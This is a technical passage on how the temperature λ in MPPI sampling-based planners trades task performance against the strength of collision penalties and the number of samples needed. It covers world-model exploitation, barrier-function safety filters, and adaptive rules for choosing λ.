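*Model-Based Offline Planning with Trajectory Pruning* (2021) filters trajectories before weighting them, keeping only those in which the model's uncertainty stays below a threshold at every step. If fewer than a fifth survive, it adds back the least uncertain of the rest. A low predicted cost could offset an uncertainty penalty, but it doesn't help a trajectory pass this filter. The method depends on uncertainty estimates that are high where the model is wrong, which the detection scores on Wall and Cube failed to provide.

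Denoising penalties have a similar aim. According to Tian and colleagues, Boney and colleagues showed a case in 2019 in which the true return fell over planning iterations while the predicted return stayed high, using a model of physical states instead of images. Boney and colleagues addressed this with an autoencoder, a network trained here to remove noise from recorded sequences of states and actions. It changes unfamiliar sequences much more than familiar ones, so the size of the change can serve as a penalty for departing from the recorded data. This penalty resembles a prior made of demonstrations and, unlike λ with a Gaussian prior, takes the states into account.

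A more direct approach is to train the model on the plans that exploit its errors. Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, studied planners that follow the gradient of the predicted cost instead of sampling. On a maze task, gradient descent reduced the predicted cost but hardly improved the true distance to the goal, whereas CEM had practically no gap between the two. This agrees with CEM's later adversarial rate of zero on a maze with the same kind of model. It also hints that sampling over a wide region smooths out narrow errors, although CEM and gradient descent differ in many other ways.

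Agrawal and colleagues first executed the gradient planner's plans in a simulator and retrained the model on the results, but this did not improve planning. Adversarial training did. They changed recorded states and actions slightly in the direction that most increased the prediction error, then trained the model to predict correctly anyway. With the retrained model, gradient planning matched or beat CEM in a tenth of the time. The training made the predicted cost a smoother function of the actions without softening the search. *SAFER* had more success retraining on a planner's own experience, but only when it updated the reward and risk predictors along with the dynamics.

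MBOP's ablations strongly support keeping the candidates close to a policy. Argenson and Dulac-Arnold drew candidates from Gaussian noise instead of the cloned policy and measured the total reward.

| Task and amount of data | Cloned policy alone | Planner with cloned policy | Planner with Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadruped, 5,000 steps | 796 | 974 | 562 |
| Quadruped, 500,000 steps | 973 | 995 | 994 |
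| Walker, 50,000 steps | 616 | 775 | 87 |
| Walker, 5,000,000 steps | 760 | 909 | 784 |

On each robot, both rows for Gaussian noise use the same horizon, noise and weighting, so the gain with more data must come from better learned predictions. A failure to find good plans therefore can't alone explain the low scores with Gaussian noise. The cloned policy helped most when the predictions were poor. Fu and Ning saw a related effect in LeWM, where starting MPPI from a cloned policy's plan raised success on Cube from 59% to 89% but did not improve it on Reacher.

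Learned value functions can compound overestimates during training. If each new value target is built from the highest value the current network predicts, the optimizer's curse makes the target too high, and the next round of training builds on that error. Argenson and Dulac-Arnold avoid this by fitting the value function to recorded returns over a fixed horizon. A temperature applied only when the planner acts cannot remove an overestimate the network has already learned.

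### Errors that are common under the prior

The model described earlier gives some plans a predicted cost of 50 when their true cost is 300. If it is wrong about one plan in five instead of one in a thousand, the average true cost is 291 at λ = 10 and 179 at λ = 50. At an infinite temperature the average is 140, the same as under the prior, although the other four fifths of the plans have an average cost of only 100. Raising the temperature can undo the harm done by selection, but it can't make the planner choose the wrongly predicted plans less often than the prior does.

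Some errors affect every plan. Suppose the goal is 10 units away, and the model predicts that an action of size u moves the robot u units when it really moves 2u. The predicted cost is ½(u − 10)², and the prior is a Gaussian centred on zero with variance σ². The average action after weighting is

u = 10σ² / (σ² + λ).

Near λ = 0 the planner chooses 10, and the robot travels 20 units and overshoots. At λ = σ² it chooses 5, and the robot arrives exactly. The higher temperature helps here because the model underestimates how far the robot moves, but it hurts when the error is reversed. If the robot moves only half a unit per unit of action, the right action is 20. Near λ = 0 the planner still chooses 10, and the robot gets halfway. Raising λ to σ² cuts the action to 5, so the robot covers only a quarter of the distance.

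Pulling actions towards zero helps when the model underestimates their effect and makes things worse when it overestimates it. On Wall the model underestimated their effect, which fits with the benefit from limiting the size of the actions there. An operator has no reason to expect a higher λ to help without knowing the direction of the error, and could correct the model if they did know it.

Missing information also causes errors of this kind, and no choice of temperature can supply it. A single image of the arm in Reacher doesn't show how fast it is moving, so the model has to predict the outcome of every plan without knowing that. When Fu and Ning let LeWM use recent frames and actions from the current episode, CEM's success rate with replanning rose from 83% to 93%.

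## What operators give up when they change the temperature

Raising the temperature sacrifices some task performance and weakens every penalty in the cost function, even where it makes the planner safer. Lowering the temperature reverses both effects, but the planner then needs more samples to compute its plan reliably.

### Performance lost at a high temperature

For a quadratic cost and a fixed prior, the loss is easy to calculate. Let h be the curvature of the cost and σ² the variance of the prior. Compared with the best action, MPPI forgoes a fraction

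(λ / (λ + hσ²))²

of the saving available over the centre of the prior. This is under 1% when λ is a tenth of hσ², 25% when the two are equal, and 83% when λ is ten times as large. The first increases in λ are nearly free, and later ones cost most of what planning achieves.

Lei and colleagues bound the loss for costs that need not be smooth or convex. With unlimited samples, the distance between the MPPI plan and the best plan is at most

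R + (D/p) exp(−g/λ).

Here R is any radius around the best plan, and p is the probability that a plan drawn from the prior lies within some smaller radius r. D is an upper limit on the distance between any two allowed plans. The gap g is the smallest excess cost, relative to the best plan, of any plan at least R away, minus the largest excess cost of any plan within r. Multiplying the bound by the steepest slope of the cost gives a bound on the excess cost.

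The temperature limit depends on the prior through p, the fraction of the prior that lies near the best plan. Suppose D is 20 times R, and the operator wants the second term to be no larger than R. Then λ must be below about g/5 if p is a tenth, and below about g/17 if p is a millionth. A planner with a poor prior therefore needs a lower temperature to guarantee the same performance.

Lei and colleagues illustrate this on a simulated four-link arm that has to move through a narrow passage. Each plan sets four joint torques at each of five steps, for a total of 20 numbers. The researchers compare two Gaussian priors, one centred on the best plan they could find offline and one centred on zero torque. Both have a standard deviation of 0.01, while the torque limits range from 0.06 to 0.10. If the best torque were at the largest limit, 0.10, it would be ten standard deviations from the centre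 of the zero-torque prior.

For their sweep of λ, they used 400,000 samples to approximate the unlimited case. Errors were smaller at low temperatures, and the well-centred prior generally did better. With that prior, however, the error in the torques did not rise steadily with λ, because a very high temperature returns the plan to the prior's centre, which is already the best plan. Raising λ costs little when the prior is centred on an excellent plan, but an operator who had such a plan would hardly need the planner. (At the lowest temperatures, even 400,000 samples probably leave nearly all the weight on one of them, so those results may not show the true limit.)

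They ran the arm in closed loop 200 times with each prior, using λ = 0.1 and 5,000 samples. The tip approached the target and stayed in a small region around it. Their theorem about such behaviour requires first choosing a long enough horizon, then a low enough temperature, then a batch large enough for that temperature. With high probability, the system then enters a region around the target within a finite time. An operator who raises λ above the theorem's threshold loses this assurance.

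More samples do not make up for a temperature that is too high. On Push-T, with λ = 4, Fu and Ning found that MPPI's success rate stayed between 59% and 64% as the number of candidates per iteration grew from 16 to 256, while CEM's rose from 74% to 87%. Executing a cloned policy's plan unchanged succeeded in 85% of episodes, but refining it with MPPI and 256 candidates reduced this to 62%. The plateau shows that sampling error was not the main problem, though the temperature may not be the only cause, because CEM narrows its noise during the search and this version of MPPI does not.

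### Penalties also lose force

λ divides the whole cost, including the terms that an engineer added for safety. Suppose two plans are equally good except that one collides, which adds a penalty of 100. The prior gives each a probability of one half, and the planner draws one plan according to the weights.

| λ | Weight of the colliding plan relative to the other | Chance of drawing it | Penalty needed for one collision in a million |
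|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.00005 | 0.005% | 138 |
| 50 | 0.14 | 12% | 691 |
| 200 | 0.61 | 38% | 2,763 |

Raising λ from 10 to 50 makes a collision about 2,600 times as likely. The higher λ keeps the controller closer to the prior, but that doesn't protect against collisions here because the prior collides half the time.

The required penalty in the last column is proportional to λ, so raising both by the same factor could be a partial remedy. The controller would pursue the task less strongly, but the penalty would keep its full effect. Many engineers just make the penalty very large. Nav2's two obstacle-avoidance terms have default collision costs of 100,000 and 1,000,000, alongside a temperature of 0.3. Each term also scales its cost by a weight, but even a cost of 100 after scaling would multiply a colliding trajectory's weight by exp(−333), which is effectively zero.

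At that setting, a moderate rise in λ would barely affect the collision cost, but it would first weaken the milder terms that keep the robot some distance from obstacles. The robot could still avoid predicted collisions but leave less room for errors in its map or position estimate.

A large penalty also fails when every sampled plan collides, because it adds the same amount to every cost and cancels out of the weights. Honda points out that the resulting "optimal" plan is infeasible.

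*Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) tested an MPPI controller with a heavy collision penalty and λ = 1,000. Without a separate safety filter, the controller violated safety in every trial of one example and in 82% of trials with a small racing car. These results are weak evidence against high temperatures, because the controller sampled only 10 trajectories per step and its designers deliberately left the cost unoptimized to provoke violations. The paper also calls λ an "inverse temperature", so 1,000 may not have been a high temperature.

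### Constraints that do not depend on λ

A hard constraint avoids the problem by giving an unsafe plan an infinite cost, so the plan's weight is exp(−∞), or zero, at any temperature. *Safe Importance Sampling in Model Predictive Path Integral Control* (Gandhi, Almubarak and Theodorou, 2023) uses this definition but does not rely on discarding samples, since few might remain. Its planner adds feedback from a barrier function, a quantity that grows without limit as the vehicle approaches an obstacle. The feedback steers each sampled trajectory away from obstacles while the planner simulates it.

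They compared this method with ordinary MPPI, whose cost function included the barrier as a term, on a simulated multirotor flying through 19 obstacles. The first test used small control noise and allowed 3 seconds, and the second used much larger noise and allowed 4 seconds.

| Test | Planner | Collided | Reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small noise | MPPI | 1.05% | 4.3% |
| Small noise | With barrier feedback | 0.84% | 68.8% |
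| Large noise | MPPI | 0.20% | 80.4% |
| Large noise | With barrier feedback | 3.50% | 95.2% |

In the second test, the safety-oriented planner crashed more often. It also flew faster and reached the target in 2.1 seconds on average instead of 3.4. The feedback is valid only near the trajectory for which the planner computed it, and large noise moves samples far from it. Giving unsafe samples no weight doesn't guarantee a safe flight either, because the average of several safe plans can still lead to a collision.

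*Exact-Safe MPPI* (Coker and Cui, 2026) also checks each action before the planner executes it. Each constraint has a function h that is positive in safe states. A filter limits how fast an action can decrease h, and this limit shrinks to zero as h does, so the system can approach the boundary but not cross it. The filter replaces any action that exceeds the limit with the nearest one that complies. The planner applies the filter at every step of every sampled trajectory and again to the averaged action.

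With several obstacles, the filter has to combine several functions. An earlier method used a smooth approximation to their minimum,

−(1/ρ) log Σ exp(−ρh_j),

which has nearly the form of MPPI's free energy, with 1/ρ as a temperature. This approximation is always lower than the true minimum. Between two obstacles it can be so much lower that the filter treats an open gap as closed. In all 1,050 simulated runs with such settings, the vehicle failed to pass through, and it nearly always stopped in front of the gap. More samples could not help, because every sampled trajectory went through the same filter.

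Coker and Cui use the exact minimum and enforce the rule for every function whose value is close to it. They recorded no violations in 4,950 gap runs across both methods. On a map with nine constraints, they tested four goals with 100 random seeds each, and the exact filter again had no violations. The smooth version had none at ρ = 5, 20 or 50, but 34 at ρ = 200 and 53 at ρ = 1,000, where it became hard to compute accurately.

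On that map, the previously published temperature of 1 gave almost all the weight to one trajectory, so Coker and Cui used 300. The increase changed how the planner pursued its goal but left the constraints intact. It could have been dangerous if collisions had carried only a finite penalty.

The guarantee holds only if the filter can always find a permitted action. The theorem also assumes continuous time, whereas a computer acts in steps, though a step of 0.002 seconds was short enough in the experiments. The engineer also has to write a function for every hazard. A filter for the racing car would not account for the marshals, whom the cost function also omitted, unless someone included them.

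### Samples needed at a low temperature

Lowering λ restores performance and the force of the penalties, but it makes the weighted average harder to estimate. Lei and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − δ, the distance between the plan from M samples and the plan from unlimited samples is at most

4u_max √(mN / (Mδ)) exp(C² / 2λ²).

Here u_max is the largest allowed action, mN is the number of values in a plan, and all costs lie between 0 and C. The number of samples, M, is under a square root, so it must grow in proportion to exp(C²/λ²) to keep the bound constant. The second column of the table gives this factor.

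| C/λ | Growth in samples according to the bound | Growth for the least favourable costs between 0 and C |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 55 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 8,100 | 5.5 |
| 10 | 3 × 10⁴³ | 5,500 |

The upper bound is loose. The proof measures the difficulty of sampling by the average squared density ratio between the tilted distribution and the prior. It then bounds this average using the variance of the cost, which it takes to be C². Costs confined to a range of width C have a variance of at most C²/4, so the exponent could be a quarter as large. A direct calculation gives an even tighter bound of cosh²(C/2λ) on the average squared ratio. The last column is based on this bound. The second column shows what would be required for normally distributed costs with a standard deviation of C, which are spread much more widely than costs between 0 and C can be.

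For the four-link arm, applying no torque gives a cost above 84 because the joints end up far from their target angles, so C is at least 84. At λ = 7, the factor exp(C²/λ²) exceeds 10⁶⁰, yet the error was already shrinking steadily at batch sizes of 50,000 or less. The bound correctly shows that sampling gets harder as λ falls, but it is too loose to use for choosing a batch size.

If λ is too low for the batch, the weights collapse, meaning one or a few samples get nearly all the weight. The planner then simulates a thousand trajectories but uses almost none of them. Honda notes that steep costs have a similar effect, for instance when many samples collide. If a hard constraint gives 90% of a batch zero weight, the effective sample size can be at most a tenth of the batch, whatever λ is.

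Collapse also makes the control jerky. The average of 100 equally weighted samples has a tenth of the random variation of a single sample. Nav2's default noise on forward speed is 0.2 metres per second, so the average varies by about 0.02. If one sample has all the weight and the cost depends little on the exact speed at that moment, the command can vary by the full 0.2 from one update to the next, many times a second. The experiments on the one-fifth-scale car showed that smoothing the output or blending in the previous plan reduces this variation without raising λ.

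Nav2's guide describes a related problem: if the obstacle terms are badly tuned, the robot may wobble as it switches to trajectories with slightly lower costs but jerkier motion. For large robots, the guide suggests reducing the weight on the term that repels the robot from obstacles. This has the same effect as raising the temperature for that term alone, so selection on all other terms stays as strict as before.

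### How operators choose λ

Most people set the temperature, λ, by hand, as Fu and Ning did for their world models. Nav2's guide leaves it at its default and recommends starting with the speed limits and the type of vehicle. According to the guide, the obstacle-repulsion weight should be the only deeper parameter users need to adjust. If the robot's turning rate chatters, the guide recommends reducing the noise on that rate.

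Even if the temperature stays at 0.3, the selection strength changes when the operator changes the cost weights. Nav2 can publish each term's contribution to the total cost, which would let the operator check whether new weights have made the planner much more selective.

A fixed temperature λ is riskier when nobody has inspected the costs. In *CoRAL* (2026), a language model writes the cost function for a robot arm, so the size of the costs can change with each task. The planner therefore chooses λ at every planning iteration to keep the effective sample size at a set fraction of the batch.

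*Biased-MPPI* (2024) uses a simpler rule based on η, the sum of the exponentials after subtracting the lowest cost. η is roughly the number of samples with significant weight. In the first example with five plans, it was 1.51 at λ = 1. If η is above a chosen band, the planner multiplies λ by 0.9 for the next step, and if η is below the band, by 1.2. Walker and colleagues also use this sum to adjust λ, but between iterations of a single search. Wang and colleagues use the entropy of the weights to control how fast λ falls.

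Liang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Guide*, normalize the costs. They set

λ = λ* × (standard deviation of the sampled costs),

where λ* is a fixed number. This is the same as rescaling each batch of costs to a standard deviation of one and using λ* as the temperature. Their aim is to keep the selection equally strict as the spread of costs changes.

A fourth method sets a KL budget ε and solves for λ. The planner looks for the distribution with the lowest expected cost whose divergence from the prior is at most ε. The solution is still an exponential tilt, and its temperature is the value that maximizes the free energy minus λε. The slope of the free energy with respect to λ is exactly the divergence of the tilted distribution, so at the maximum the divergence equals ε. On a batch of M independent draws from the prior, the planner can estimate the divergence as

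log M + Σ w_m log w_m

and adjust λ until this matches the budget. The estimate falls as λ rises, so repeatedly halving an interval finds the answer quickly without simulating any more trajectories. For the five steering plans, a budget of 0.3 nats gives a temperature of about 3.

Three of these rules fix a measure of how far the controller departs from the sampling distribution. The KL budget fixes the average log of the density ratio. The effective sample size, divided by M, estimates the inverse of the average squared ratio. The quantity M/η estimates the largest ratio, so the rule in *Biased-MPPI* comes close to setting a quantilizer's q, although it was not designed to do so. With 1,000 samples and η held near 10, the largest ratio in the batch is about 100. Taylor's guarantee does not apply here, because the planner executes an average and its sampling distribution moves with the plan.

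### How normalization hides danger

With normalized costs, the weights depend only on how many standard deviations separate the plans' costs. λ* therefore sets a fixed strength of selection, and the weights stay the same even if every difference in cost becomes a thousand times larger.

Scaling the temperature with the standard deviation of the costs can make a collision penalty ineffective. Suppose half the sampled plans collide, and the penalty P is much larger than every other difference in cost. The standard deviation is then P/2, so with λ* = 1 the temperature is also P/2. Each colliding plan gets exp(−2), or 0.14, times the weight of a collision-free plan, and colliding plans together get 12% of the total weight. This share is the same for a penalty of 100, which gives the temperature of 50 from the earlier example, and a penalty of one million, which gives a temperature of 500,000.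 If 90% of the samples collide, they get 24% of the weight.

The five steering plans show how the other rules respond. Each rule in the table is set to give λ = 3.6 in the ordinary scene, so they all start with the same weights. Plans D and E then run into an obstacle and incur a penalty of 1,000.

| Rule | λ after the obstacle appears | Weight on the two colliding plans |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed λ | 3.6 | practically none |
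| Standard deviation of the costs | 493 | 8% |
| Effective sample size of 3.55 | 518 | 9% |
| KL budget of 0.24 nats | 536 | 9% |
| η of 2.65 | 7.6 | practically none |

Only three safe plans remain. Giving the two colliding plans no weight would cut the effective sample size to 3 or less and require a divergence of at least 0.51 nats. Whether its target is set on effective sample size or on divergence, the planner can meet it only by raising λ until the colliding plans regain weight. The rule based on η avoids this because its target is below 3, but it would fail in the same way if only two plans were safe.

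An operator can reduce the risk by choosing a stricter target. With λ* = 0.1, normalization would have set the temperature to 49 and given colliding plans almost no weight, but it would also have made selection ten times as strong in ordinary scenes, with the sampling problems that strong selection causes. It is better to remove the plans that violate a constraint first, then apply the rule to the costs of the rest. That would leave only plans A, B and C, and the standard deviation of their costs would set λ to 0.8.

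The operator should also record the λ that the rule chooses. A jump from 3.6 to 493 shows at once that the options have become much worse, which is not visible in the normalized weights. The planner could respond to such a jump by slowing down or calling a fallback controller. With the gradual rule in *Biased-MPPI*, this signal would come late, because λ takes 26 steps to rise a hundredfold. It then takes 44 steps to fall back, so for a while after the danger has passed, the planner would weaken every penalty that still applies.
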